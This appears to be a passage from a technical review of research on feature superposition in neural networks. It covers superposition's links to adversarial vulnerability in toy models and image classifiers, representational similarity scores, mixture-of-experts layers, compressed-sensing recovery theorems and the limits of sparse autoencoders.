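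The rival explanation that is hardest to exclude also predicts a loss proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. In this explanation, known as the variance-limited regime, many neurons work on the same task, and averaging their partly independent errors reduces the loss. A measured exponent near 1 is therefore consistent with both this explanation and superposition. Liu and colleagues respond that the variance-limited regime assumes too many neurons per feature, while superposition assumes too few, and that the size of real vocabularies makes superposition more plausible for language models. Training on a synthetic language with a known, limited number of features $n$ could distinguish the two. Under superposition, the loss due to interference should fall to zero once $m$ reaches $n$, because the features' directions no longer have to overlap, whereas averaging would continue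 to reduce the loss as $1/m$.

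## 2025 and 2026: tests of the predictions about robustness and measurement

The interference that raises a narrow network's loss may also make the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, in which small changes to an input cause an error. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition has this effect. Three groups tested the idea in 2025, each measuring superposition in its own way, and their results only partly agree.

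### How small overlaps add up

In the toy model, each output depends on the inputs through one row of the Gram matrix $W^\top W$. For feature 1, that row is $(1,0,0,0,\dots)$ without superposition and something like $(1,\epsilon,-\epsilon,\epsilon,\dots)$ with it. With superposition, an attacker can raise output 1 by slightly increasing every input that has a positive entry in the row and slightly decreasing every input that has a negative one. Each change alone has almost no effect on the output, but the effects add up.

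Suppose feature 1 has an overlap of 0.1, positive or negative, with each of 400 other features, and the attacker may change the input vector by a total length of 0.1. Without the overlaps, output 1 could change by at most 0.1. With them, the best attack changes it by

$$0.1\times\sqrt{1+400\times0.1^2}\approx0.22,$$

leaving out the ReLU and the bias. Four fifths of this comes from the 400 other inputs, none of which changes by more than 0.005. If the limit applied to each input separately, the overlaps would matter far more, because changing every input by $\eta$ would change the output by $41\eta$ instead of $\eta$.

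For directions of length 1, the square root in this formula equals $1/\sqrt{C_i}$, where $C_i$ is the feature's capacity. When features use the whole space and share it equally, the squared effect of the best attack is therefore proportional to the number of features per dimension.

That fits what Elhage and colleagues found. With attacks limited to a tenth of the average input's length, the networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They had to calculate the attacks from the weights, because searching by gradient descent worked badly when most of the ReLUs were at zero. More training data wouldn't remove the weakness, since overlapping directions remain the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

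Elhage and colleagues also predicted that robust networks would perform worse and be easier to interpret, because they would have to give up superposition. Attacks should also transfer from one network to another if correlations in the data lead both to arrange their features alike. In a brief trial, adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks with 80 per cent of the inputs' magnitude. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to apply any of this to real networks, because there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

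### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the toy experiment with $n=100$ features, $m=20$ dimensions and 30 networks, with $p$ from 1 down to 0.1. Using the 2022 attack method, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension. A more standard gradient attack, with a little noise added to get past inactive ReLUs, gave the same upward trend except for one striking dip, at the sparsity where features form antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but it may occur because the two outputs of a pair can't both be positive unless the biases are positive, so an attack can raise only one of them at a time.

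The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because changing $p$ changes the data as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue in response that sparser inputs should, if anything, be harder to attack, since they activate fewer ReLUs. Their stronger evidence comes from adversarial training, which lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension with sparsity held fixed. However, the retrained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so how features overlap seems to matter as well as how much.

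Gorton and Lewis needed a proxy for superposition in a real network, because nobody has a list of its features. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs to resist attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. A simpler explanation may be that adversarial training makes a network discard information, since activations that carry less information are easier to reconstruct whether or not the remaining features overlap.

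They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active latents in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. Attacking many overlapping features at once should produce a large increase like the first, but unfamiliar inputs might activate extra latents for other reasons.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided the need for a proxy by treating the classes of a classifier as its features. The direction of each class is then simply a row of the final weight matrix. In their synthetic task, each input number is evidence for one of $n$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the evidence to $h=Wx$ and gives class $i$ the score $w_i\cdot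 h$. (The decoder has its own weights, but after training they nearly match the encoder's.)

To turn class $s$ into class $t$, an attacker adds a small vector $\delta$ to the input. This raises the score of $t$ relative to that of $s$ by $(w_t-w_s)\cdot W\delta$. For a $\delta$ of fixed length, the increase is largest when

$$\delta\ \propto\ W^\top(w_t-w_s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_i\ \propto\ w_i\cdot(w_t-w_s).$$

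The best attack therefore changes the evidence for an unrelated class $i$ whenever that class overlaps more with one of the two attacked classes than with the other. For example, if $w_1=(1,0)$, $w_2=(0,1)$ and a third class is at $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 is proportional to $(-1,1,0)$ and leaves the third input unchanged. If the third class is at $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ instead, the best attack becomes proportional to $(-1,1,-\sqrt2)$ and is about 1.4 times as effective for its length, although both networks have three classes in two dimensions.

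Attacks found by gradient search had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the formula for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. High similarity is expected in a linear network, because the formula is the gradient of the score difference. An attack that only estimates gradients from the network's outputs still reached 0.79 for the 90-class case.

The transfer test is more informative. Rotating all of a network's directions together leaves the formula unchanged, so two networks with the same overlaps have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When inputs were active in pairs, 33 per cent transferred. When neighbouring classes around a ring tended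 to be active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98 per cent transferred. The 2022 prediction about transfer holds in this setting, including its condition that correlations must determine the arrangement.

They also removed the superposition. With $m=n$, the network gave each class a perpendicular direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one, and a network that compares the evidence accurately can't be fooled in that sense. With more classes than dimensions, the share of inputs classified correctly under attack fell quickly:

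| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, $m=2$ | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy under attack, $m=5$ | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, which might explain some of the drop along each row. But it can't explain the difference between 11.1 per cent for eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2 per cent for ten classes in five.

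For real images, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers. They measured how much each attack pushed the image towards every uninvolved class, and compared this with the amount predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The higher correlation is partly built in, because with two dimensions all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, even though they no longer followed the overlaps closely, so these networks have other weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

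The effect also appeared without a deliberately narrow layer. In a network with 384 dimensions before its final layer, the number of dimensions that carried most of the variance fell from 29 to 6 under stronger weight decay, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, may therefore make attacks through overlapping classes easier.

### When adversarial training adds features

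If robustness required giving up superposition, adversarial training should always reduce the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a count they call effective features. They fit a sparse autoencoder to a layer, add up the activation of each latent over many inputs, and divide by the total to get its share $s_i$. The count is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

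$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i\Big).$$

Suppose four latents have total activations of 8, 4, 2 and 2. Their shares are $\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18,\tfrac18$, the entropy is 1.21 and $F$ is about 3.4. A layer of two neurons would then have 1.7 effective features per neuron, which is the paper's measure of superposition. $F$ would be 4 if all four latents had equal totals, and 1 if one latent accounted for all the activation.

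In toy models with known features, the count of effective features correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights. In image classifiers, adversarial training raised the count to as much as twice its starting value on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60 per cent on tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain effective features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

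Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features as a defense against adversarial attacks, while networks without it have to remove features. They also report exceptions, such as networks whose feature count rose under mild adversarial training but fell below its starting value under stronger training.

The count measures how evenly a network uses the latents, not the angles between them. In the example, making the four totals equal would raise $F$ from 3.4 to 4 without changing any latent's direction. The count can also fail to detect superposition. Three overlapping features in a plane with shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent give $F\approx1.9$, which is less than one effective feature per dimension. Bereska and colleagues describe $F$ as the number of neurons needed to avoid interference, but it is safer to follow their advice and use it only for comparisons.

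Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies changed and measured. Stevinson and colleagues measured overlaps between class directions and varied the width to see how the attacks changed. Bereska and colleagues varied the training and measured how many latents the network used. A network can have more features and also be more robust if it arranges them in a way that makes attacks less effective. Gorton and Lewis had already seen that the arrangement matters.

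The two results on ResNet-18 may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis's networks had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a far harder task than CIFAR-10, so on Bereska and colleagues' account those networks are more likely to lose features. The test images may also contribute to the difference, because Bereska and colleagues fitted a single trend to clean and attacked images and used stronger attacks on the networks trained against stronger attacks. If attacked images activate more latents, as Gorton and Lewis found, some of the increase could come from the images.

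The simple prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition has not held up, at least by this measure. The claim that overlap can create vulnerability is better supported, with good evidence from small networks. It is unknown how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers overlap explains, because no one in these studies could change the overlaps throughout a real network while keeping its features the same.

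### Identical features that look different

Superposition also complicates comparisons between networks. Researchers often show the same inputs to two networks, or to a network and an animal, and score how similar the activations are. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, showed that two networks can get a low score even if they represent exactly the same features. (This is a different group from the one that studied scaling laws.)

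One common score comes from representational similarity analysis. It takes the inner product between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs, and correlates the results from one network with those from the other. Let networks $a$ and $b$ have encoding matrices $W_a$ and $W_b$ and Gram matrices $G_a$ and $G_b$. For two inputs with feature vectors $x$ and $y$, the inner product in network $a$ is

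$$(W_ax)\cdot(W_ay)=x^\top G_a\,y.$$

Assume that the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaged over independent pairs of inputs, the product of $x^\top G_ay$ and $x^\top G_by$ is $\operatorname{tr}(G_aG_b)$, so the correlation is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(G_a^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(G_b^2)}}.$$

This limit depends only on the overlaps between the features' directions, not on the features themselves. Liu and colleagues derived the same limit for another popular score, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which first subtracts the average activation.

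For example, two networks can each store four features in two dimensions. Network $a$ stores features 1 and 2 as one antipodal pair and features 3 and 4 as another, while network $b$ pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both store the features equally well. Their Gram matrices have the same four diagonal entries, but their nonzero off-diagonal entries are in different places, so the numerator is 4, the denominator is 8 and the CKA score is only $\tfrac12$.

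If both encoding matrices are random and Gaussian, the expected score is roughly $m/(m+n+1)$, where $m$ is the network's width and $n$ is the number of features. With $n=1000$, the score is 0.09 at $m=100$. Wider networks can score higher even if they share fewer features. Two networks of width 300 with 1,000 features each, half of them shared, would score about 0.12. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, wider networks that shared fewer features also scored higher.

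Superposition isn't the only cause of these low scores. At $m=n$ nothing needs to overlap, but the formula still gives about one half because random directions aren't perpendicular. Two randomly oriented tight frames would have an expected score of $m/n$, which equals 1 there.

Real networks may also differ from each other less than random matrices do. When Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers from different starting points, the overlaps between class directions in one network correlated with those in another at 0.80 to 0.99. Correlations in the data seem to make networks arrange these directions similarly, which lets attacks on one network transfer to another and should keep the networks' similarity scores higher than those of random matrices.

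Liu and colleagues propose comparing recovered features instead of activations. In simulations with known features, a decoder trained to recover them brought the score close to 1 whenever the layer was wide enough. Sparse autoencoders trained only on activations achieved much of the same improvement. The theorems of 2026 address how far such recovery can be trusted in general.

They then compared DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained vision models. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's sparse latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is consistent with superposition, but the latents could have predicted better even without it, because the autoencoders had twice as many latents as the layer had dimensions and their training explicitly rewarded predicting one model's activations from the other's latents.

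### Mixture-of-experts networks

The robustness studies all used networks that run every neuron on every input, so they don't test the prediction that mixture-of-experts networks have less superposition. A mixture-of-experts network divides many of its neurons into groups, called experts, and a small router chooses which experts to run on each input. The toy models suggest both why this might reduce overlap and where the prediction could fail.

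Suppose a layer has to represent 1,000 features and can run only 100 neurons at a time. An ordinary layer of 100 neurons has ten features per neuron. If every feature occurred only in inputs sent to one expert, ten experts of 100 neurons each could take 100 features apiece, and no features would need to share neurons. But if 200 of the features, such as grammatical ones, occur everywhere, every expert needs those 200 plus 80 of the other 800, or 280 features for 100 neurons. That is 2.8 features per neuron, fewer than in the ordinary layer of 100 neurons but more than in an ordinary layer of 1,000, which has one. The prediction therefore depends on whether the networks being compared have the same number of running neurons or the same total number.

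Routing also makes features less sparse within an expert. A feature active on 1 per cent of all inputs is active on 10 per cent of an expert's inputs if that expert receives a tenth of the inputs, including all those with the feature. In the toy models, overlap raises the loss more when features are denser, which is a second reason to expect less overlap. However, the experts in a transformer read from and write to the same residual stream, and adding experts doesn't widen it, so any reduction might be limited to the neurons inside the experts. A direct test would train networks with and without experts on known features, with the same number of neurons running on each input, and count how many features a single decoder can read from each expert and from the shared stream.

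## 2026: recovery theorems from compressed sensing and frame theory

Basis pursuit can recover $n$ features, $k of them active at once, from a layer of width on the order of $k\log(n/k)$, but a single network layer can't perform the optimisation this requires. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues could therefore use the lower bounds of compressed sensing but not its recovery guarantees. In 2026, theorists proved guarantees for decoders simple enough to be a single network layer.

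### Storing linearly and reading linearly

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means $h=Wx$, as in the toy models. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector $v_i$ whose inner product with $h$ is close to the feature's value. Elhage and colleagues had treated the second claim as a consequence of the first.

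To compare the two, Garg and colleagues fixed a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and required

$$|v_i\cdot Wx-x_i|<\varepsilon$$

for every feature $i$ and every input $x$ that has at most $k$ nonzero entries, all between $-1$ and 1. The same probes have to work for all these inputs. In the version for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order $k^2\log n$ is enough and that a width of order

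$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac nk$$

is necessary. Both bounds treat $\varepsilon$ as a constant.

The upper bound uses each feature's own direction as its probe. If all the directions have length 1 and coherence below $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features shift a reading by less than $k\times\varepsilon/k=\varepsilon$. Such directions can be found by setting each entry of $W$ to $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ at random with equal probability. The chance that two given directions overlap by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$, and there are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so a suitable $W$ exists once $m$ reaches $4\ln n/\mu^2$. Setting $\mu=\varepsilon/k$ gives $m=4k^2\ln n/\varepsilon^2$.

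For a fixed $k$, the number of readable features therefore grows exponentially with the width. The next layer can't use all of them at once, though, because each of its neurons applies only one probe. Adler and Shavit showed that computing new features requires far more neurons than reading existing ones.

### Why a narrow layer must fail

The lower bound has to cover probes that differ from the feature directions, so its proof uses the $n\times n$ matrix of inner products $v_i\cdot w_j$, which has rank at most $m$. The diagonal entries must be within $\varepsilon$ of 1. An off-diagonal entry counts as large if its absolute value exceeds $\varepsilon/k$. No row can contain $2k$ large entries, because at least $k$ of them would have the same sign, and an input with those $k$ features active would shift the reading by more than $\varepsilon$.

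If the layer is too narrow, some row must contain that many. The first step uses a theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003. An $r\times r$ matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below $\eta$ in absolute value has a rank of at least order

$$\frac{\log r}{\eta^2\log(1/\eta)}.$$

With $\eta$ proportional to $\varepsilon/k$, this is of order $(k^2/\log k)\log r$. If $m$ is smaller, every group of $r$ features contains a pair that interferes, meaning that one of the pair's two entries is large.

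The second step shows that many interfering pairs force some row to have many large entries. In a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair, every group of $r$ points contains a line. Turán's theorem then implies that the graph has at least $n^2/(2r)-n/2$ lines, so the rows average at least $n/(2r)-\tfrac12$ large entries. For $r=n/(4k+1)$ this bound is exactly $2k$, so some row has at least $2k$ large entries and the decoder fails.

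The proof works only for tolerances above $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt n$. With a million features, this threshold is about 0.07 for $k=10$ and 0.2 for $k=20$, but it is above 2 for $k=100$, which makes the theorem vacuous. Garg and colleagues consider the condition mild because they have in mind a $k$ of order $\log n$.

The table compares the three formulas, using natural logarithms and leaving out all constants.

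| Features $n$ | Active $k$ | $k\log(n/k)$ | $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ | $k^2\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 61 | 190 | 345 |
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 1 million | 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 184 | 800 | 2,072 |

Only the growth of these numbers is meaningful, since they are not widths. Doubling $k$ from 10 to 20 nearly doubles the requirement for basis pursuit but quadruples the upper bound for linear probes. Multiplying the number of features by a thousand raises the value of each formula by only 50 to 60 per cent. The constants matter a great deal in practice. At $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ the random construction needs 16 times the value in the last column, or about 22,000 neurons for a million features with ten active. With 100 active it would need more than two million neurons, over twice as many as giving every feature its own neuron.

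Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't remove the factor of $k^2$. Suppose each feature is on or off, and its output should be positive exactly when it is on. An increasing activation function preserves order, so if it separates the two cases, a threshold on the linear reading does too. Garg and colleagues proved nearly the same lower bound for such thresholds. They state it for $k<\sqrt n$, but their proof applies Alon's theorem to groups of $n/(4k+1)$ features and requires each group to have more than $k^2$ features, so it only works for $k$ up to roughly $n^{1/3}$.

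### Probes and directions can differ

Two features at 45 degrees, with directions $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, interfere if each feature's direction is also used as its probe. They don't interfere with the probes $v_1=(1,-1)$ and $v_2=(0,\sqrt2)$, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Interference in reading a feature depends on the angle between its probe and the other feature's direction.

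Garg and colleagues take this to an extreme. Let $c_1,\dots,c_n$, $a$ and $b$ be nearly perpendicular unit vectors, and set

$$w_i=c_i+3a,\qquad v_i=c_i+3b.$$

Any two feature directions now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and so do any two probes, while a feature's direction and its own probe have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. The probes still work because $v_i\cdot w_j$ is about 1 when $i=j$ and about 0 otherwise. However, the proof's bound on the width rises by a factor of 256, and the vectors must be long. If all the directions and probes have length close to 1 and the error is small, each probe must nearly match its feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

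The example is relevant to the debate about feature geometry because two similar directions in a language model needn't interfere if later layers read them with different probes. It may also explain why a sparse autoencoder learns two different vectors for each latent. The encoder's vector would be the probe, and the decoder's vector would be the feature direction.

### Typical inputs need less width

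The factor of $k^2$ comes from inputs where all the interference on one feature has the same sign. If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels, and the total is closer to $\sqrt k$ than to $k$ times a typical overlap.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved a theorem for this case. The feature directions are random unit vectors, and each serves as its own probe. Fix a set of $k$ active features and give them any values between $-1$ and 1, as long as the values don't depend on the directions. Without noise, every reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

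$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

For a million features with ten active, $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=0.01$, this gives about 1,530 neurons, compared with about 22,000 for the guarantee that covers every input.

So a linear decoder can match the scaling of basis pursuit, up to logarithmic factors, if it is allowed to fail on rare inputs. But those inputs may not be rare in a language model. Prieto and colleagues found that related words get similar directions, so when an input mentions several related words, each would push the readings for absent related words in the same direction. Vompa assumes that which features are active is independent of how their directions overlap.

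### Which features are active?

The theorem for random directions leaves out the bias and the ReLU of the 2022 decoder. Ivanitskiy and colleagues kept both, in a paper from August 2026, but changed the aim. Instead of minimising squared error, they asked when

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

is positive for exactly the active features. They restricted the features to the values 0 and 1, since no threshold can distinguish a feature with a tiny value from interference.

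In their first model each feature is on independently with probability $p$. For directions of length 1 they choose the bias

$$b_i=-\tfrac12-p\sum_{j\ne i}w_i\cdot w_j,$$

which puts the threshold halfway between off and on and subtracts the average interference. The value that enters the ReLU is then

$$x_i-\tfrac12+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)(x_j-p).$$

It has the right sign whenever the sum is smaller than $\tfrac12$ in absolute value. The sum averages zero. If the directions form a tight frame, its variance is at most $pn/m$, or $k/m$ if $k=pn$ now stands for the average number of active features. Bernstein's inequality limits how often a sum of small independent terms strays far from its average. Applied to all $n$ outputs, it shows that they are all correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

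$$k\ \le\ m\left(\frac1{8\ln(2n/\delta)}-\frac\mu6\right).$$

When the coherence $\mu$ is well below $1/\log n$, the layer can therefore handle an average of order $m/\log n$ active features.

The condition on coherence is hard to meet at realistic sizes. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions and $\delta=0.01$, the right-hand side is positive only if $\mu$ is below 0.04. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.07 at that size, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. The decoder still works on them, since Vompa's bound allows about 65 active features at that size. The theorem misses this because Bernstein's inequality treats every overlap as if it could be as large as the largest one.

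### Every set of active features

The second model requires the decoder to be correct for every on/off input with at most $k$ active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues reduced this to a test that a computer can run on any $W$. When feature $i$ is off, the others can raise its output by at most the sum of its $k$ largest positive overlaps. When it is on, they can lower its output by at most the sum of the absolute values of its $k-1$ most negative overlaps. A suitable bias exists if and only if, for every feature, these two sums add to less than $\|w_i\|^2$. The test only requires sorting each row of the Gram matrix, whereas the corresponding condition for basis pursuit is hard to check.

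For the three arrows at 120 degrees, every overlap is $-\tfrac12$. The first sum is zero and the second is $(k-1)/2$, so the decoder identifies any two active features but not three. This matches the earlier calculation, where two active features came out at half strength and three cancelled out. An opposite pair and a pentagon both pass the test only for $k=1$.

In an equiangular tight frame every overlap is $+\mu$ or $-\mu$. The first sum in the test is therefore at most $k\mu$ and the second at most $(k-1)\mu$, so the decoder works if their total, $(2k-1)\mu$, is less than 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that for $n>m+1$ at least one feature has enough overlaps of each sign to fail the test as soon as $(2k-1)\mu$ reaches 1. The largest $k$ the decoder can handle is then exactly

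$$\left\lfloor\tfrac12\lceil1/\mu\rceil\right\rfloor,$$

or about $\sqrt m/2$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. For 50 features in 25 dimensions, $\mu$ is $\tfrac17$ and the limit is three. The paper illustrates the decoder on this same frame with a set of six active features, which it identifies correctly. Some sets of four would defeat it.

Gaussian random directions do somewhat worse in theory. With probability at least 90 per cent, the decoder can handle every input with up to order $\sqrt{m/\log n}$ active features, but fails on some inputs beyond order $\sqrt m$. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, these bounds place the limit between 4 and 336, a gap wide enough that the logarithmic loss may come partly from the proof.

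Where the lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies, no linear readout with a threshold can handle more than order $\sqrt m$ active features on every input. An equiangular tight frame with the 2022 decoder is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible.

The theorem for random inputs allows more active features than the worst-case theorem only when the layer is large. If an equiangular tight frame existed for a million features in 10,000 dimensions, the worst-case theorem would cover every set of up to 50 active features, and the theorem for random inputs would cover an average of 49. For 100 million features in a million dimensions, the limits would be about 500 for the worst case and an average of about 5,100 for random inputs.

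### What the theorems leave out

Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that the 2022 decoder can identify the active features among far more features than it has dimensions, without any optimisation. In 2022 this had been observed in trained networks. The theorems assume a given $W$ and don't address how training would produce it. Experiments by Cowsik and colleagues and Ivanov and colleagues suggest that trained networks often come close to tight frames, but nobody has proved that gradient descent leads to them.

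The theorems also don't cover some of the networks that trained best in 2022. For example, suppose 400 features are arranged in 200 perpendicular opposite pairs, and each feature is on with probability 0.01. An average of four features are active at once, and the decoder fails only if both members of some pair are on, so it identifies the active features on 98 per cent of inputs. But this arrangement has coherence 1, so the random-input theorem doesn't apply, and the worst-case theorem guarantees recovery only when one feature is active.

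The theorem's biases can also differ in size from those of trained networks. If the directions add up to zero, the theorem gives every feature the same bias, $-\tfrac12+p$, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that trained networks also learn nearly equal, slightly negative biases. But doubling the outputs so that an active feature's output is about 1 gives the theorem's network diagonal entries of 2 and biases near $-1$, while the 512-feature network of Cowsik and colleagues had 1.29 and $-0.18$. That network had to reproduce values anywhere between 0 and 1, and biases near $-1$ would have set the smaller ones to zero.

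### Finding the directions

All of these guarantees assume a known $W$. Inferring the directions from activation vectors alone can be impossible, even when the features would be easy to read with $W$ known. For example, if two features always occur together at equal strength, anyone who knew $w_1$ and $w_2$ could read both, but the data contains only multiples of $w_1+w_2$, and no method could work out from it how to divide that sum.

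In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) develop a three-step method they had proposed in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) for extracting a network's features. First, identifiability theory, which studies when data determines a model's hidden variables, shows that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features up to an unknown linear map. Second, sparse coding undoes that map, with guarantees from compressed sensing. Third, tests based on behavioural tasks check whether the results match concepts that people recognise.

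The framework gives a reason to expect $h=Wx$, which the toy models assume. The second step is the hardest to justify, because the standard guarantees of compressed sensing require a known $W$ and the first step leaves it unknown. Justifying it requires a theorem about dictionary learning.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proved a recovery theorem for sparse autoencoders. (These are not the groups who studied polygons and training time.) The theorem assumes that each activation vector is a non-negative combination of at most $k$ features, where $k$ stays constant as $n$ grows. Each feature must be substantially strong on average when present, and the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular. No feature may occur too often with any other: among the inputs that contain feature $i$, the share that also contain feature $j$ must be well below $1/\sqrt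 n$.

Under these conditions, the data determines the directions, apart from their order and length. Any other set of directions that fits the data and meets the same conditions either matches the original set or splits some of its features into several.

Their second theorem shows that training can find the directions. Each latent of the autoencoder has a fixed negative bias, so it responds only to inputs close to its own direction. With enough latents, some will start slightly nearer to feature $i$ than to any other feature. Such a latent responds mostly to inputs that contain feature $i$, and each training step pulls it towards the average of those inputs. The other features rarely occur with feature $i$, so they contribute little to the average, and the latent soon aligns with $w_i$.

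The proof also assumes that the feature directions are random and Gaussian, that all features occur about equally often, and that the autoencoder's output is scaled down so far that the latents don't affect one another. It requires a very large autoencoder. For 256 features, with three equally strong ones active at a time, the leading term of the formula calls for more than $256^{2.5}$ latents, or about a million. Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 2,048. They suggest that fewer are enough in practice because latents do interact: once one has learned a feature, that feature drops out of the error and the others stop moving toward it.

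The limit on co-occurrence is the assumption least likely to hold for language. In simulations, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt n$, which is 6 per cent for 256 features. For a million features the limit is 0.1 per cent, and "December" surely appears with "Christmas" more often than that. Chen and colleagues also trained a practical version of their method on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method produced consistent features across runs, but without a list of the model's true features, nobody can check whether it recovered them.

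Shi and colleagues also describe a 2026 result by Liu for functions that are sums of terms, each depending on the input along one direction. Liu's method recovers the directions from noisy outputs, even when there are more directions than dimensions. It requires the researcher to choose the inputs, which isn't possible with activation data collected from ordinary text.

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

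Low reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features. For example, four features could lie in a plane as two opposite pairs along the axes, while an autoencoder has four latents in the same arrangement, rotated by 30 degrees. Each latent uses the same unit vector for encoding and decoding, with a ReLU in between. Within each pair, one latent handles positive components of $h$ and the other handles negative ones, so together the four reconstruct every point $h$ in the plane exactly, even though no latent matches a feature.

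Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that this is a general problem. Their framework covers sparse autoencoders, transcoders (which predict a component's output from its input) and crosscoders (which reconstruct several layers or models at once). They assume non-negative features so rare that the loss is nearly a sum over inputs with one active feature. This loss is zero whenever the method reproduces each feature direction separately. When there are more latents than features, many solutions do this. Some of these solutions recover none of the features, as the researchers also demonstrated on synthetic data with four known directions.

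Tang and colleagues state the approximation for $p\le1/n$, with an error of at most $n^2p^2C$, where $C$ is the largest squared error on any input. At $p=1/n$ this bound equals $C$, so it restricts nothing. The bound is informative only when most inputs have no active features.

They also describe how training can get stuck. Suppose two perpendicular features each have a value of 1, and the autoencoder has two latents. One responds equally to both features and outputs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for either, while the other never activates. The total loss is 1, against 0 for the correct solution. Changing only the encoder weights or only the decoder weights doesn't reduce the loss while the second latent stays inactive. This gives a reason for the common practice of restarting latents that have stopped responding. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some latents to directions already known from other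 evidence, which improved recovery in their tests.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider autoencoders that have no biases and reuse their encoder weights for decoding. They claim that $W^\top$ is an optimal encoder when the features are independent and their directions form opposite pairs or polygons. Even with this encoder, the recovered values are often too small or zero. In one of their examples, which uses the three arrows at 120 degrees, features with values $(0.7,0.5,0.3)$ are recovered as $(0.3,0,0)$.

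In this arrangement, the network maps $(0.7,0.5,0.3)$ and $(0.4,0.2,0)$ to the same activation vector, so no decoder could be guaranteed to do better on that example. The input $(1,1,0)$ is a fairer test. The autoencoder returns it at half strength, but a better decoder could recover it if at most two features were ever active.

Cui and colleagues also proved that, in the limit of extremely rare features, the encoder $W^\top$ is optimal and returns the correct values if no overlaps are positive. They claim that it is the only optimal encoder, up to the order of the latents, when there are exactly as many latents as features. That can't be true for every such arrangement if the activation function is a ReLU, because the two opposite pairs meet the conditions and the rotated latents also have zero loss.

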